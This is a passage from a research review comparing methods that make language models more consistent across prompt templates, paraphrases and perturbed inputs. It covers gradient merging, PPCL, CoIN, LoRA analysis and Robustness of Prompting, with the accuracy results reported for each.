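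In the two small models, merging roughly halved the variance of each example's score across templates, counting only examples that the model solved with at least one template. Merging also made the small Llama model somewhat less accurate and the small Qwen model more accurate. The gap between the best and worst templates over a whole dataset hardly changed.

Greater consistency did not always make answers better. Sadrieh examined six difficult questions by hand. The merged Llama model gave the same answer to four of them with every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

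The advantage disappeared in the two larger models. Sadrieh trained only these with LoRA, and suggests that the matrices LoRA adds lack a common set of coordinates in which to compare signs. But model size could also be the reason. The larger models already varied less than half as much across templates as the smaller ones, which left less to improve.

### Why the added losses transferred poorly

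In the same comparison, mixing all the templates at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. PPCL was best on the larger Llama model but did worse on both Qwen models than training on a single template. CoIN was steadier but rarely beat the random mixture.

PPCL made the Llama models' outputs more alike across the templates of their training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks with new templates. The models had apparently learned to treat particular wordings alike without learning a general rule for recognising equivalent instructions. Such a rule matters less in the tests by Qiang and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same kind of request.

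CoIN fell short partly because it compares hidden states at the last token of the answer, when the model has already received the correct answer as part of its training text. In use, a model begins its answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and CoIN barely affected the separation there.

Sadrieh tested this by moving the loss to the end of the prompt in the two small models. Hidden states for different wordings of the same example became much more alike relative to those for other examples, with the difference in cosine similarity rising from 0.21 to 0.61 in Llama and from 0.08 to 0.61 in Qwen. But the variation across templates stayed the same or rose slightly, and the answer score fell by 0.4 points in Llama and 4.4 in Qwen.

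This is direct evidence against the idea that paraphrases get different answers because their hidden states lie far apart. The clustering of hidden states on ParaRel had already given reason to doubt that idea. Among the methods Sadrieh compared, those with better alignment at the end of the prompt tended to be more accurate, but producing the alignment brought no improvement.

Sadrieh tuned the weight of PPCL's added loss on only one model and took CoIN's settings from its original paper, so better settings might have improved both methods. The main score measured how closely a generated answer matched the expected wording, so differences in format counted as sensitivity. When the models only ranked the permitted answers by probability, the gaps between templates shrank, and on the larger Qwen model most methods were statistically tied.

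### What a successful repair proves

These experiments all show that a network can become more consistent without a change to its design. ParaRel's result is the most informative because consistency also improved on relations that were not in the training data. Kassner and Schütze trained a true/false classifier on their artificial language, and its results support the same limited conclusion about negation.

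However, fixing a weakness does not show what caused it. Dong and colleagues note that adversarial training also works on networks trained from scratch, so we would expect it to work on BERT whether the weakness came from pre-training, the labelled examples or both. The same applies to Yang and colleagues' method, which changes the pre-trained weights and the classifier together while training on labelled data.

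A better test of whether fine-tuned models inherit the weakness would be to repair the pre-trained model first, fine-tune it as usual and then test the result. Elazar and colleagues did this on a small scale, fine-tuning their more consistent BERT to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and testing it on paraphrased questions. It did no better than a model fine-tuned from the original BERT. The repair had improved consistency by about six points, which may have been too little to matter, or fine-tuning may have undone it. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that fixing a pre-trained model also fixes the models developers build on it.

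A repair can also leave the original flaw in place. With LoRA, an altered input passes through both the frozen pre-trained weights $W_0$ and the added matrices, whose product is $BA$. If the alteration changes a hidden state by $\epsilon$, the resulting change inside an attention head is

$$\epsilon W_0 + \epsilon BA$$

Li and colleagues reason that since training can't remove the pre-trained part, it should keep the added part small. But $\epsilon BA$ could cancel some of $\epsilon W_0$. The model would then be less sensitive to the alteration, even though its pre-trained weights responded to it exactly as before.

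Some methods reduce these weaknesses without changing the model's weights. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) first instructs a model to correct the errors in a question, then has a model answer the corrected version. On six sets of arithmetic problems, scrambled or altered letters lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 77.5%, and the method brought it back to 82.2%. When irrelevant facts were added to the questions, the method raised accuracy from 58.9% to 74.0%. If the same model corrects and answers the questions, it must already have been able to work out most of the damaged text. Fine-tuning that achieves a similar gain may likewise teach a model to use an ability it already has.

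Evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning helps against kinds of perturbation that were not in the training data. Yang and colleagues' classifiers resisted synonym swaps after training on text with blanks, and CoIN's training on paraphrases helped with typos, but PPCL's gains did not carry over to a different task. Sadrieh's experiments varied only the templates, so they don't show whether merging gradients helps with misspellings. Mu and colleagues derived their instructions for correcting errors from examples of the same five kinds of damage that they tested.
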